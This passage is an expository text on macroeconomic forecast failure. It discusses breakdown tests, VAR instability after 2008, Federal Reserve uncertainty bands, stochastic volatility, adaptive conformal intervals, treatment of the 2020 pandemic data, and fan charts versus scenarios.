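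Even a perfect breakdown test could not settle the dispute about 2008, because it could not distinguish a location shift from an increase in σ. A location shift that biases the forecasts by −1.19 points raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 1.67, and so does an increase in σ from 0.5 to 1.29. For this reason, Casini and Perron advise against abandoning a model just because it fails the test.

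Giacomini and Rossi also use surprise losses to predict breakdowns. The forecaster regresses each one on information available at the forecast origin, such as the previous surprise loss:

SLₜ₊₁ = a + b·SLₜ + error

If a is 0 and b is 0.4, the surprise loss of 2.64 in the first recession quarter implies a surprise loss of about 1.06 in the next. The expected squared error is then 1.31, so a typical miss would be 1.14 points instead of 0.5. The estimate of b depends on earlier breakdowns in the data. Past losses alone cannot predict the first miss, though other predictors in the regression might.

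Giacomini and Rossi tested the Phillips curve as a way to predict US inflation from unemployment. They found a forecast breakdown and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. The volatility is consistent with larger shocks, and the change in interest-rate policy is a change in the economy's behaviour, so both explanations may be partly right.

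### Breaks and forecast accuracy

Rossi argues in her survey that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. Her simplest examples use an equation in which an outcome depends on one predictor:

yₜ = βxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Let x be bank lending, measured as a deviation from its mean. The forecaster ignores lending and always forecasts that y will be zero. The expected squared error is the variance of ε plus β² times the variance of x.

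| Case | β | Variance of x | Variance of ε | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| β doubles and shocks shrink | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Lending becomes more volatile | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

When β doubles, the economy has changed but the forecasts are exactly as accurate as before, so a break does not always make forecasts worse. Forecasts can also get worse while β and the shocks to y stay the same, as happens when lending becomes more volatile. If an economy switches between regimes, a linear model of it can forecast well in some years and badly in others without any break.

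The argument that a break can occur without making forecasts fail relies on two changes cancelling each other out. They would cancel exactly only by coincidence, though they could plausibly offset each other in part. The argument that forecasts can fail without a break depends on what counts as a break. Rossi means a change in the coefficients that researchers usually study, such as β. But the variance of lending is also a parameter of the economy, and it did change in her example.

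Rossi concludes that people interested in forecasts should test the forecasts rather than the parameters. That is sensible advice for deciding whether to trust a model, but repairing it also requires knowing what changed. Intercept correction, for example, helps after a location shift but not when only the shocks have grown. Rossi also cites Francis Diebold's argument that forecast tests may have less power than in-sample tests for examining a specific feature of a model.

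### Vector autoregressions after the crisis

*Have Standard VARs Remained Stable Since the Crisis?* (Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence of a break in 2008. Its VAR models US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation excluding food and energy, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, using data from 1985Q1 to 2015Q2.

Aastveit and colleagues compared 33 versions of the model. In one, the coefficients never changed, and in each of the others they all changed at one of 32 dates between 2000 and 2009. They first treated all 33 as equally likely, then updated the probabilities using the data. The probability of no break fell to practically zero, and the probability of a break in 2008Q2 or 2008Q3 rose to 97 percent.

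A few enormous shocks could produce such a result without any break. Aastveit and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with heavy-tailed shocks, using a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The probability of a break in 2008 was then 82 percent, with another 17 percent for 2007. Under different settings for how far the coefficients were likely to move, the probability for 2008 was 100 percent in both exercises. This is good evidence against one or two outliers accounting for the whole result.

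Another set of models allowed the coefficients and the size of the shocks to change separately. The estimated dates depended on which of these could change. When both could, the coefficients changed in 2008Q4 and the size of the shocks in 2013Q1. When only the size of the shocks could change, the estimated date was 2009Q3. Neither heavy tails nor a single change in variance fully represents a volatile spell that begins and ends within two years.

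To see which relationships had changed, Aastveit and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 2008Q2 and gave it the actual path of GDP through 2015Q2. Interest rates and inflation mostly stayed inside the model's bands, near the bottom. Unemployment moved outside them, first rising far more than the model predicted from GDP and later falling far faster. Payroll employment, which they added in another version of the model, behaved much as expected in the recovery. Adding a credit spread did not bring unemployment back inside the bands.

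When Aastveit and colleagues allowed a break in 2008 and fitted the model to all the data, unemployment fell inside the bands. They argue that it would have stayed outside if extreme shocks had been responsible. This result is weaker evidence of a change than the break probabilities, because the model with the break was fitted to the same outcomes it was predicting and had extra coefficients to help it fit them.

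The unemployment result also has limited bearing on forecasts of GDP, because the exercise takes the path of GDP as given and so cannot show whether the mean of GDP growth shifted. In the 2014 version, Aastveit and colleagues do forecast GDP growth. They used data up to the end of 2011 to forecast growth for 2012 and 2013, using coefficients estimated on different periods.

| Data used to estimate the coefficients | Growth forecast for 2012 (%) | Growth forecast for 2013 (%) |
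|---|---|---|
| 1961–2008 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 1961–2011 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1985–2011 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Actual growth | 1.6 | 3.1 |

All three forecasts were too high. With coefficients estimated on data from before 2009, the model forecast a rapid rebound that did not happen. Adding three years of data to a sample of nearly fifty years lowered the forecast for 2012 by two points. A change in the economy's behaviour would explain this, but extreme observations strongly influence estimated coefficients even when that behaviour has not changed.

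Methods that adapt to change had mixed success in real-time forecasts for the recovery, from 2009Q3 to 2015Q1. Aastveit and colleagues compared models with drifting coefficients and models fitted to data windows of different lengths, and found that none was clearly best. Stock and Watson had found much the same in the 1990s.

### Larger shocks or stronger responses

Aastveit and colleagues' result appears to contradict Stock and Watson's 2012 finding that the old factors explained the recession about as well as ever. Cheng, Liao and Schorfheide also used a factor model, but found that the loadings changed drastically. Aastveit and colleagues say the two factor studies differ because they measure the factors on different scales.

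In a factor model, the movement in a series is a loading multiplied by a factor. Suppose a series has a loading of 0.5 on a factor with a standard deviation of 1, and the movement caused by that factor then doubles. An economist can describe this as a rise in the factor's standard deviation to 2, with the loading unchanged, or as a rise in the loading to 1, with the standard deviation unchanged. Stock and Watson fixed the size of the loadings, so the change appeared as larger shocks, whereas Cheng, Liao and Schorfheide fixed the variance of the factors, so it appeared as stronger responses.

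The data can distinguish these accounts only if the responses of different series change by different proportions. If housing's response to a factor doubles while exports respond as before, rescaling the factor cannot account for both. The shift in unemployment relative to GDP is a change of this kind.

*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that changing coefficients mean the economy has changed. It studies a broad class of economic models in which people understand how the economy works and the processes generating the shocks are stable. It proves that in these models, the coefficients of the linear equations describing the economy change if and only if the underlying relationships are non-linear.

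For example, suppose financial stress, s, always reduces growth by 0.2s². A small increase in stress then lowers growth by 0.4 points per unit when s is 1 and by 1.2 points per unit when s is 3. A linear model fitted in calm years, with s near 1, would have a coefficient near −0.4, and one fitted in a crisis, with s near 3, would have a coefficient near −1.2. A break test could easily find a break between the two periods, although the rule connecting stress to growth never changed and the larger shock only moved the economy to a steeper part of the same curve.

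In US data, Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues find that a few common factors drive most of the changes in coefficients. These factors move closely with measures of economic uncertainty and of finance's contribution to the real economy. A model built on them forecast better than the standard model, in which each coefficient drifts independently. This pattern fits a non-linear economy, but it does not rule out real changes in behaviour. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues show that the coefficients can also change in a linear economy if policy rules or other outside conditions change.

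They also cite simulations by Benati and Surico, who made the central bank in an artificial economy respond more strongly to inflation. This one change altered the coefficients and error variances in every equation of the VAR. An economist who saw only the VAR estimates would have had trouble identifying the policy change behind them.

### Telling a shift from large shocks as the data arrive

At the forecast origin, the forecaster has even less to go on. Suppose something unusual has begun in the growth example and three explanations are equally likely:

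- a lasting shift, which biases every forecast by the same amount, up or down, with a standard deviation of 1.41 points
- one large shock, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, after which shocks return to normal
- a volatile spell, in which every shock has a standard deviation of 1.5 points

Under the first explanation, the first error combines the bias with an ordinary shock, so its standard deviation is √(1.41² + 0.5²), or 1.5 points. The first error therefore has the same distribution under all three explanations and can't help distinguish between them, but later errors can. The table shows the probability of each explanation as the errors from the four-quarter recession arrive.

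| Quarter | Forecast error | Lasting shift | One large shock | Volatile spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.70 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | −1.19 | 68% | 6% | 25% |
| 3 | −1.19 | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | −1.19 | 97% | under 1% | 3% |

The errors are so even that evidence of a shift accumulates quickly. A shift moves the average error away from zero without changing the spread around that average, whereas a volatile spell only increases the spread. Intercept correction also helps distinguish a shift from a single shock. After a shift, the corrected forecast's next error averages zero, but after a single shock of −1.7 points it averages +1.7, because the forecaster has carried forward a disturbance that is already over. The correction worked for British quarterly growth, which suggests that errors there persisted.

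A single shock to an omitted variable, such as bank lending in the earlier example, can still cause persistent errors. If the link between lending and growth is stable, adding lending to the model would distinguish this case from a shift in mean growth. The later errors should disappear if the lending shock caused them, and remain if mean growth shifted for another reason.

Such comparisons are fragile with real data. Shi's six one-quarter-ahead forecast errors for US GDP, from 2008Q1 to 2009Q2, were −2.2, 0.3, −3.3, −5.6, −2.1 and 0.0 in units of the model's standard deviation. With the same relative sizes of shift and shock as in the example, the odds are more than 100 to 1 in favour of a volatile spell over a lasting shift. But a model in logarithms has a larger standard deviation, which divides the errors by about 1.7. Their spread then looks ordinary while their average still looks low,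 and the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of a shift. Assuming smaller shifts and shocks weakens both results without reversing either.

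## Whether intervals can be built to cover the next large shock

During a recession, a forecaster often can't tell a shift in a series' mean from a run of large shocks. An interval wide enough to cover either would still be useful. Statisticians and central banks have tried to build one from forecasters' past errors, from models whose volatility changes over time, and from rules that widen the interval each time an outcome falls outside it.

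### Bands from past forecast errors

An ARIMA interval uses the model's own residuals. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve instead uses the errors of past forecasts. The Fed collects forecasts from six sources, including its own officials, its staff and two surveys of private forecasters. For each horizon, it calculates each source's root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) over the past 20 years and averages the results across sources. The band is the officials' median forecast plus or minus that average. If the errors are normal and average zero, the band should contain 68 percent of outcomes, which the Fed rounds to 70. A 95 percent band would be about twice as wide.

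Past forecast errors reflect wrong models as well as shocks. However, six forecasters provide less information than it seems, because the correlation between their errors is typically 0.85 to 0.98. A 20-year window therefore contains only about 20 separate one-year errors, and the interval's width depends heavily on whether one of those years was a crisis.

The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2007) give the error margins that officials published just before the recession. Most officials projected growth of 1.8 to 2.5 percent for 2008, with a margin of ±1.3 points. A 2011 estimate put 2008 growth at −3.3 percent, which is 5.45 points below the middle of the projected range, or 4.2 times the margin. Officials also projected unemployment of 4.8 to 4.9 percent for the end of 2009, with a margin of ±0.9 points, but it reached nearly 10 percent.

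The table shows, in percentage points, how the bands changed as these errors, and later those of the pandemic, entered the window. The last column comes from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025). Forecasts made later in the year are more accurate, so the first two columns are comparable only with each other, as are the last two.

| Forecast | Autumn, 1986–2006 | Fourth quarter, 1996–2015 | Second quarter, 1996–2015 | Summer, 2005–2024 |
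|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, same year | ±0.6 | ±0.88 | ±1.40 | ±1.7 |
| GDP growth, next year | ±1.3 | ±1.75 | ±2.06 | ±1.8 |
| GDP growth, two years ahead | ±1.4 | ±2.20 | ±2.19 | ±2.2 |
| Unemployment, same year | ±0.2 | ±0.13 | ±0.39 | ±0.9 |
| Unemployment, next year | ±0.6 | ±0.80 | ±1.26 | ±1.4 |
| Unemployment, two years ahead | ±0.9 | ±1.49 | ±1.80 | ±1.9 |
| Consumer prices, same year | ±0.3 | ±0.24 | ±0.75 | ±1.0 |
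| Consumer prices, next year | ±1.0 | ±0.98 | ±1.04 | ±1.7 |
| Consumer prices, two years ahead | ±1.0 | ±1.07 | ±1.04 | ±1.4 |

After 2008, the bands around two-year-ahead forecasts of growth and unemployment widened by more than half, but those for consumer prices hardly changed. In 2020, the bands therefore made some allowance for another financial crisis but almost none for a burst of inflation. The price bands widened only after prices, on the Fed's preferred measure, had risen by 5.8 percent in 2021 and 6.0 percent in 2022.

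A single disaster has a limited effect on a 20-year average. If 19 errors are of the typical size of 1.3 points and one is 5.45 points, the RMSFE is

√[(19 × 1.3² + 5.45²)/20] = 1.76

This is almost exactly the ±1.75 in the table, though partly by coincidence, because the window also no longer included the years before 1996. Even a 95 percent band of that width around the 2007 projection would have reached down only to about −1.3 percent, and the revised figure for 2008 is well below that. The first published figure, a fall of 0.2 percent, would have been just inside a 95 percent band based on the older errors.

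If the Fed keeps its current procedure, the errors for 2008 will drop out of the window in 2029. Reifschneider and Tulip acknowledge that their bands implicitly assume a crisis like that of 2007–09 every 20 years and would overstate uncertainty if such crises were rarer.

They also checked coverage and found that 63 to 78 percent of the growth errors and 73 to 85 percent of the unemployment errors were within one RMSFE, depending on the horizon. But they counted the same errors they had used to set the width, so the check can't show how the bands would do in a new crisis. Heavy-tailed errors would produce a high share like the one for unemployment.

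### Letting volatility change

A stochastic volatility model widens the interval as soon as large shocks arrive, without waiting for a yearly update. In its simplest form, an AR(1) gets a second equation for the size of its shocks:

yₜ = μ + φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + σₜzₜ

ln σₜ² = ln σₜ₋₁² + ηₜ

Here zₜ is a standard normal shock, and ηₜ is a random change in the logarithm of the variance. The forecaster cannot observe σₜ, so must infer it from the size of recent shocks, usually by simulation.

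A cruder rule behaves in much the same way and is easy to follow by hand. Let each quarter's variance be 0.9 times the previous variance plus 0.1 times the latest squared error. In the growth example, where σ starts at 0.5 points, the four-quarter recession gives these 95 percent intervals:

| Quarter | Forecast error | Interval around the forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.70 | ±0.98 | Outside |
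| 2 | −1.19 | ±1.41 | Inside |
| 3 | −1.19 | ±1.52 | Inside |
| 4 | −1.19 | ±1.62 | Inside |

With constant volatility, all four outcomes fell outside the intervals. The rule still misses the first quarter, because the calm years contain no sign of the coming shock. It also doesn't improve the forecasts, which remain too high throughout and would need intercept correction. After eight normal quarters the interval is still ±1.34, which is unnecessarily wide for much of the recovery.

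Clark (2011), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts From Bayesian Vector Autoregressions With Stochastic Volatility*, tested models of US growth, unemployment, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, using the data available when each forecast would have been made. Adding stochastic volatility materially improved the accuracy of the forecast distributions. Later studies mostly agree, and the intervals from their stochastic volatility models have coverage closer to the stated level than those from models with constant variance.

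Much of this gain may come from calm years, when a constant-variance model fitted to both the 1970s and the Great Moderation has intervals that are too wide. Most test periods consist mainly of calm quarters, so a model with changing volatility can improve average coverage just by narrowing the intervals in those quarters.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction drops the normal distribution altogether. The basic version, called split conformal prediction, works with any forecasting model:

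1. Fit the model to the first part of the data.
2. Forecast m later periods and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort these errors and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the intended share of misses.
4. Add that error to the new forecast, and subtract it, to get the interval.

With 99 stored errors and a target miss rate of 10 percent, the forecaster uses the 90th smallest error. The method assumes that the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 percent, even if the model is badly wrong.

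Errors from calm years and a recession aren't exchangeable, because the large ones arrive together at the end. Unless the interval is unbounded, it also can't extend further from the forecast than the largest stored error. Among 92 calm quarters in the growth example, the largest error would typically be about 1.3 points, smaller than the 1.7-point error in the first recession quarter. In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) simulated an abrupt change in the economy and found that split conformal intervals meant to cover 90 percent of outcomes covered 52 percent.

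In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which changes the working value of α after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the target, αₜ is the value used for the current interval, missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ (gamma) sets the speed of adjustment. With a 10 percent target and a γ of 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5. Starting from 10 percent, three misses in a row lower αₜ to 5.5 percent, then to 1 percent, then below zero, at which point the interval becomes unbounded.

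The next table applies this to the same recession. The widths assume a long record of normal errors from the calm years.

| Quarter | Forecast error | αₜ | Interval around the forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.70 | 10% | ±0.82 | Outside |
| 2 | −1.19 | 5.5% | ±0.96 | Outside |
| 3 | −1.19 | 1.0% | ±1.29 | Inside |
| 4 | −1.19 | 1.5% | ±1.22 | Inside |

If the third outcome had also been a miss, a forecaster with 99 stored errors would have had to publish intervals running from minus to plus infinity for the next nine quarters. Such intervals are useless because they contain every possible outcome.

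The attraction of the method is a guarantee that holds for any data, with no assumption about the economy. The value of αₜ can't go further below zero than γ, because an unbounded interval never misses and the next step must be upward. For the same reason it can't go further above 1 than γ. Adding up the updates over T periods gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (sum of α − miss over the T periods), with t = T

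The left side is never larger than 1 + 2γ, so the average miss rate differs from the target by at most (1 + 2γ)/(γT). With a γ of 0.05, this is 22/T. The bound becomes useful within a decade or so for daily data, but it is too loose to be much use for quarterly data. After 25 years, or 100 quarters, the miss rate could still be 22 points from the target, and the bound would take 550 years to shrink to one point. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the intervals erratic. At 0.2, a single miss makes the next interval unbounded.

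The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over the long run, so intervals can meet it while missing every recession quarter if they cover nearly all the others. Some of the coverage that brings the average back to target may come from unbounded intervals.

### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage alone is easy to achieve with very wide intervals, and narrow ones are easy to produce by ignoring coverage. The interval score, which the M4 competition also used, combines the two, and lower scores are better:

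score = width + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the interval

For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 points for each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval, half the penalty for a 95 percent interval.

Under these penalties, forecasters expect the best score from a 90 percent interval that, by their own estimate, leaves a 5 percent chance of an outcome on each side. Raising the top of the interval by a tiny amount always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times as much whenever the outcome is above the top. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom.

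### A comparison through the inflation surge

Oancea compared a new method with six other conformal procedures on 48 series. Of these, 28 tracked inflation in the euro area and in each of the 27 European Union countries, 13 contained US economic and energy data, and seven contained daily financial data. All seven procedures used the same point forecasts and aimed for 90 percent coverage one step ahead.

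The new method gives more weight to past errors from periods that resemble the present in date, recent values of the series and estimated regime. It then adjusts αₜ much as Gibbs and Candès do. Three of the methods it is compared with extend the adaptive update. The fully adaptive one combines several values of γ, the strongly adaptive one combines rules that start at different dates, and the PID controller, borrowed from engineering, also uses the running total of misses. The table ranks the methods from 1 (best score or narrowest intervals) to 7.

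| Method | Average coverage | Coverage of worst series | Series below 85% | Average score rank | Average width rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oancea's method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 10 | 3.10 | 5.60 |
| Fully adaptive | 88.3% | 80.8% | 12 | 2.73 | 3.92 |
| Basic adaptive update | 88.4% | 79.5% | 12 | 4.38 | 5.52 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 20 | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Rolling window | 84.1% | 65.5% | 24 | 5.52 | 3.44 |
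| PID controller | 82.5% | 65.5% | 25 | 4.52 | 3.94 |
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 30 | 5.56 | 2.06 |

Adjusting the intervals after misses clearly helps, since the basic update alone raises coverage of the worst series from 52 to 80 percent. Beyond that, better coverage requires wider intervals. The strongly adaptive method had the best interval score on 32 of the 48 series, with intervals about a fifth narrower than those of Oancea's method, but its coverage fell below 80 percent on five series, while coverage with Oancea's method was at least 80 percent on every series.

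The case for Oancea's method over the fully adaptive one is weaker. Their worst cases are practically the same, the difference in their average calibration is not statistically significant, and the fully adaptive intervals are narrower and score better. When Oancea removed the parts of the new method one at a time, the score worsened by 11.8 percent without the adjustment of αₜ, but by only 0.7 percent without the regime weights. Most of the reliability therefore comes from adjusting αₜ, which the rival methods also do. The long-run guarantee also applies only to a single value of γ, while the default version averages several.

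The inflation surge of 2021–23 is the closest thing to a large shock in these data. Oancea plots the intervals for Germany and Romania, where the new method's intervals widened sooner than the fully adaptive method's and had better coverage during the transition. Across all 28 inflation series and the whole test period, the new method's coverage was about 88 percent. The surge hit every country at about the same time, so the 28 series provide much less evidence than 28 separate shocks would. Oancea used revised data throughout and expects somewhat weaker results in real time.

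The choice of forecasting model also mattered, because elaborate calibration has less error to correct when the point forecasts are good. The main results use a machine-learning model that was much less accurate than a linear autoregression on these series. With the autoregression, which is the closest of the five models to ARIMA, Oancea's method covered 90.1 percent of outcomes and the strongly adaptive method covered 89.1 percent.

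All the adaptive methods do worse at longer horizons because they can't adjust for a miss until the outcome is known. A forecaster predicting 12 months ahead must wait a year to find out whether an interval failed.

| Months or days ahead | Oancea's method | Fully adaptive | Strongly adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 87.3% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
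| 12 | 84.2% | 82.2% | 78.6% |

At 12 steps ahead, split conformal prediction had the best average score rank, although it doesn't adapt. On one series, Oancea's method returned unbounded intervals for up to 17 percent of long-horizon forecasts. Oancea left those intervals out of the average scores, which therefore look better than they should.

### What to do with the data from 2020

The pandemic was a harder test for forecast intervals than 2008. US unemployment jumped in April 2020 by far more than anyone would have predicted from postwar data. Federal Reserve officials submitted no projections in March 2020.

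Their later forecasts, by contrast, were too low. According to the Federal Reserve's *Table data for charts presented with Summary of Economic Projections* (2020), the median projection that September was for GDP to fall 3.7 percent over 2020 and rise 4.0 percent over 2021. As measured in 2025, GDP fell 1.0 percent and then rose 5.7 percent. The error for 2020 was more than twice the ±1.26 points that Reifschneider and Tulip report for current-year forecasts made in the third quarter. Because output collapsed and mostly recovered within the year, 2020 looks unremarkable in annual figures. This may be why the Fed's band for next-year growth is narrower now than it was in 2015, even though the data behind it now include the pandemic.

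The problem is harder to avoid with quarterly or monthly data. Suppose that GDP in the growth example falls by 7.3 percent in one quarter, rises by 7.3 percent in the next, and grows by its average of 0.7 percent in the third. The table shows the results for an AR(1) fitted to 92 ordinary quarters and these three. The third row uses the simple volatility rule above and keeps φ at 0.3.

| Treatment | Estimate of φ | 95 percent interval right after the rebound |
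|---|---|---|
| Keep all the data, constant volatility | −0.34 | about ±2.2 |
| Discard the pandemic quarters | 0.30 | ±0.98 |
| Keep all the data, changing volatility | 0.30 | ±7.35 |

Two observations change the sign of φ, and the model then forecasts a bad quarter after every good one. The volatility rule treats the shocks as the start of a lasting rise in volatility, so its intervals are still about ±5 points two years later. The rule also fails during the pandemic itself, because its interval widens to ±5.0 points after the first shock but growth in the rebound is 9 points above the forecast.

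Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, favour excluding a few months of extreme data from the estimation. Their VAR did poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but when they excluded those months, its later forecasts were about as good as the median professional forecast. This result is for point forecasts, and excluding the largest shocks could still make the intervals too narrow.

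Lenza and Primiceri (2022) make that objection in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020*. They accept that dropping the data may be harmless for estimating the coefficients but say it vastly understates uncertainty about the future. They keep the observations and let volatility jump by a separately estimated multiple in each of the first three months, then fade. This down-weights the extreme observations, so a quarter whose shock has 16 times the usual standard deviation counts 1/256 as much as an ordinary one in estimating φ. The forecaster still allows for volatility in the months that follow.

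Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens (2024), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, model outliers throughout the sample. Their version of stochastic volatility allows some shocks to be far larger than usual for a single period, while ordinary volatility drifts slowly. This model fitted the pandemic period best and did at least as well as conventional stochastic volatility in earlier data. It also spares forecasters from deciding by hand which months were abnormal.

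Later events don't clearly favour either side. US growth was 1.3, 3.2 and 2.5 percent in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so narrow intervals for output would soon have been reasonable again. But inflation went far outside its usual range.

Only a model that includes occasional outliers can account for the next one, and even that barely changes a 95 percent interval. The change would be small even if each quarter in the growth example had a 1 percent chance of a shock ten times the usual size.

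| Stated coverage | Ordinary shocks only | With a 1 percent chance of an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±0.98 | ±1.02 |
| 99% | ±1.29 | ±1.5 |
| 99.5% | ±1.40 | ±3.4 |

A quarter that bad comes about once in 25 years, or one quarter in 100. A 95 percent interval can miss one quarter in 20 and still be correct, so it need not cover such a quarter. Covering it requires a much higher stated probability or a different way of describing the risk.

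### Wider intervals or separate scenarios

One response is to widen the published interval permanently. The interval score roughly indicates whether this is worthwhile. For the four-quarter recession, the table compares three fixed intervals around a moving-origin forecast, all scored as 95 percent intervals.

| Interval | Average score per calm quarter | Total score over the recession | Break-even number of calm quarters per recession |
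|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.98 | 2.34 | 61.8 | |
| ±1.20 | 2.51 | 29.6 | about 190 |
| ±1.96 | 3.92 | 15.7 | about 29 |

Doubling the width is worthwhile only if a recession like this follows every seven years of calm or less, but widening by about a fifth is worthwhile even if such recessions are nearly 50 years apart. The example makes the smaller change look better than it otherwise would, because three of the four errors happen to fall just inside ±1.2. Still, it suggests that a forecaster whose intervals are estimated from calm years should widen them somewhat without trying to cover every error. Extending only the bottom of the interval would halve the added width in calm quarters, and the growth-at-risk studies suggest that most of the extra risk is on the downside.

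The other response is to keep ordinary intervals and describe disasters separately. The main test case is the Bank of England, which has published fan charts since the mid-1990s. These charts show shaded bands spreading out from the central forecast, and the Bank's policymakers have used judgement to set the bands' width and tilt. Reifschneider and Tulip cite work by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, who question whether the Bank accurately judged which way the risks tilted.

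In 2024, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts and publish selected alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations, attracted little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly.

A scenario starts from a specific cause, such as a collapse in house prices or a jump in energy costs, and can show how it would affect output and how the central bank would respond. A wider interval can't do this, and many policymakers mainly want to know what to prepare for. A scenario can also describe an event with no precedent in the data, for which any estimated probability would be little better than a guess.

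A scenario without a probability can't be wrong, so nobody can check afterwards whether the forecaster took the risk seriously enough. Forecasters also choose scenarios by judgement, and Reifschneider and Tulip note that people regularly underestimate uncertainty, even when they are experts or have been warned about it. Fannie Mae's house-price test before 2008 was such a scenario, and it was far too mild. Outsiders can score intervals against outcomes, although one or two crises provide little evidence about the tails.

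The Fed combines a statistical band with officials' opinions. Alongside each projection, officials say whether uncertainty is higher or lower than over the past 20 years and which way the risks tilt. In October 2007, most of them rated uncertainty about growth as unusually high and the risks as tilted towards weaker growth. This warning was useful, but it didn't change the width of the published band. In December 2019, the share of officials who called uncertainty higher exceeded the share who called it lower by only 24 percentage points.

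Federal Reserve officials have also warned of unusually high uncertainty too often for the warning to mean much. In the Fed's record from October 2007 to June 2025, officials who rated uncertainty about growth as lower than usual never outnumbered those who rated it as higher.
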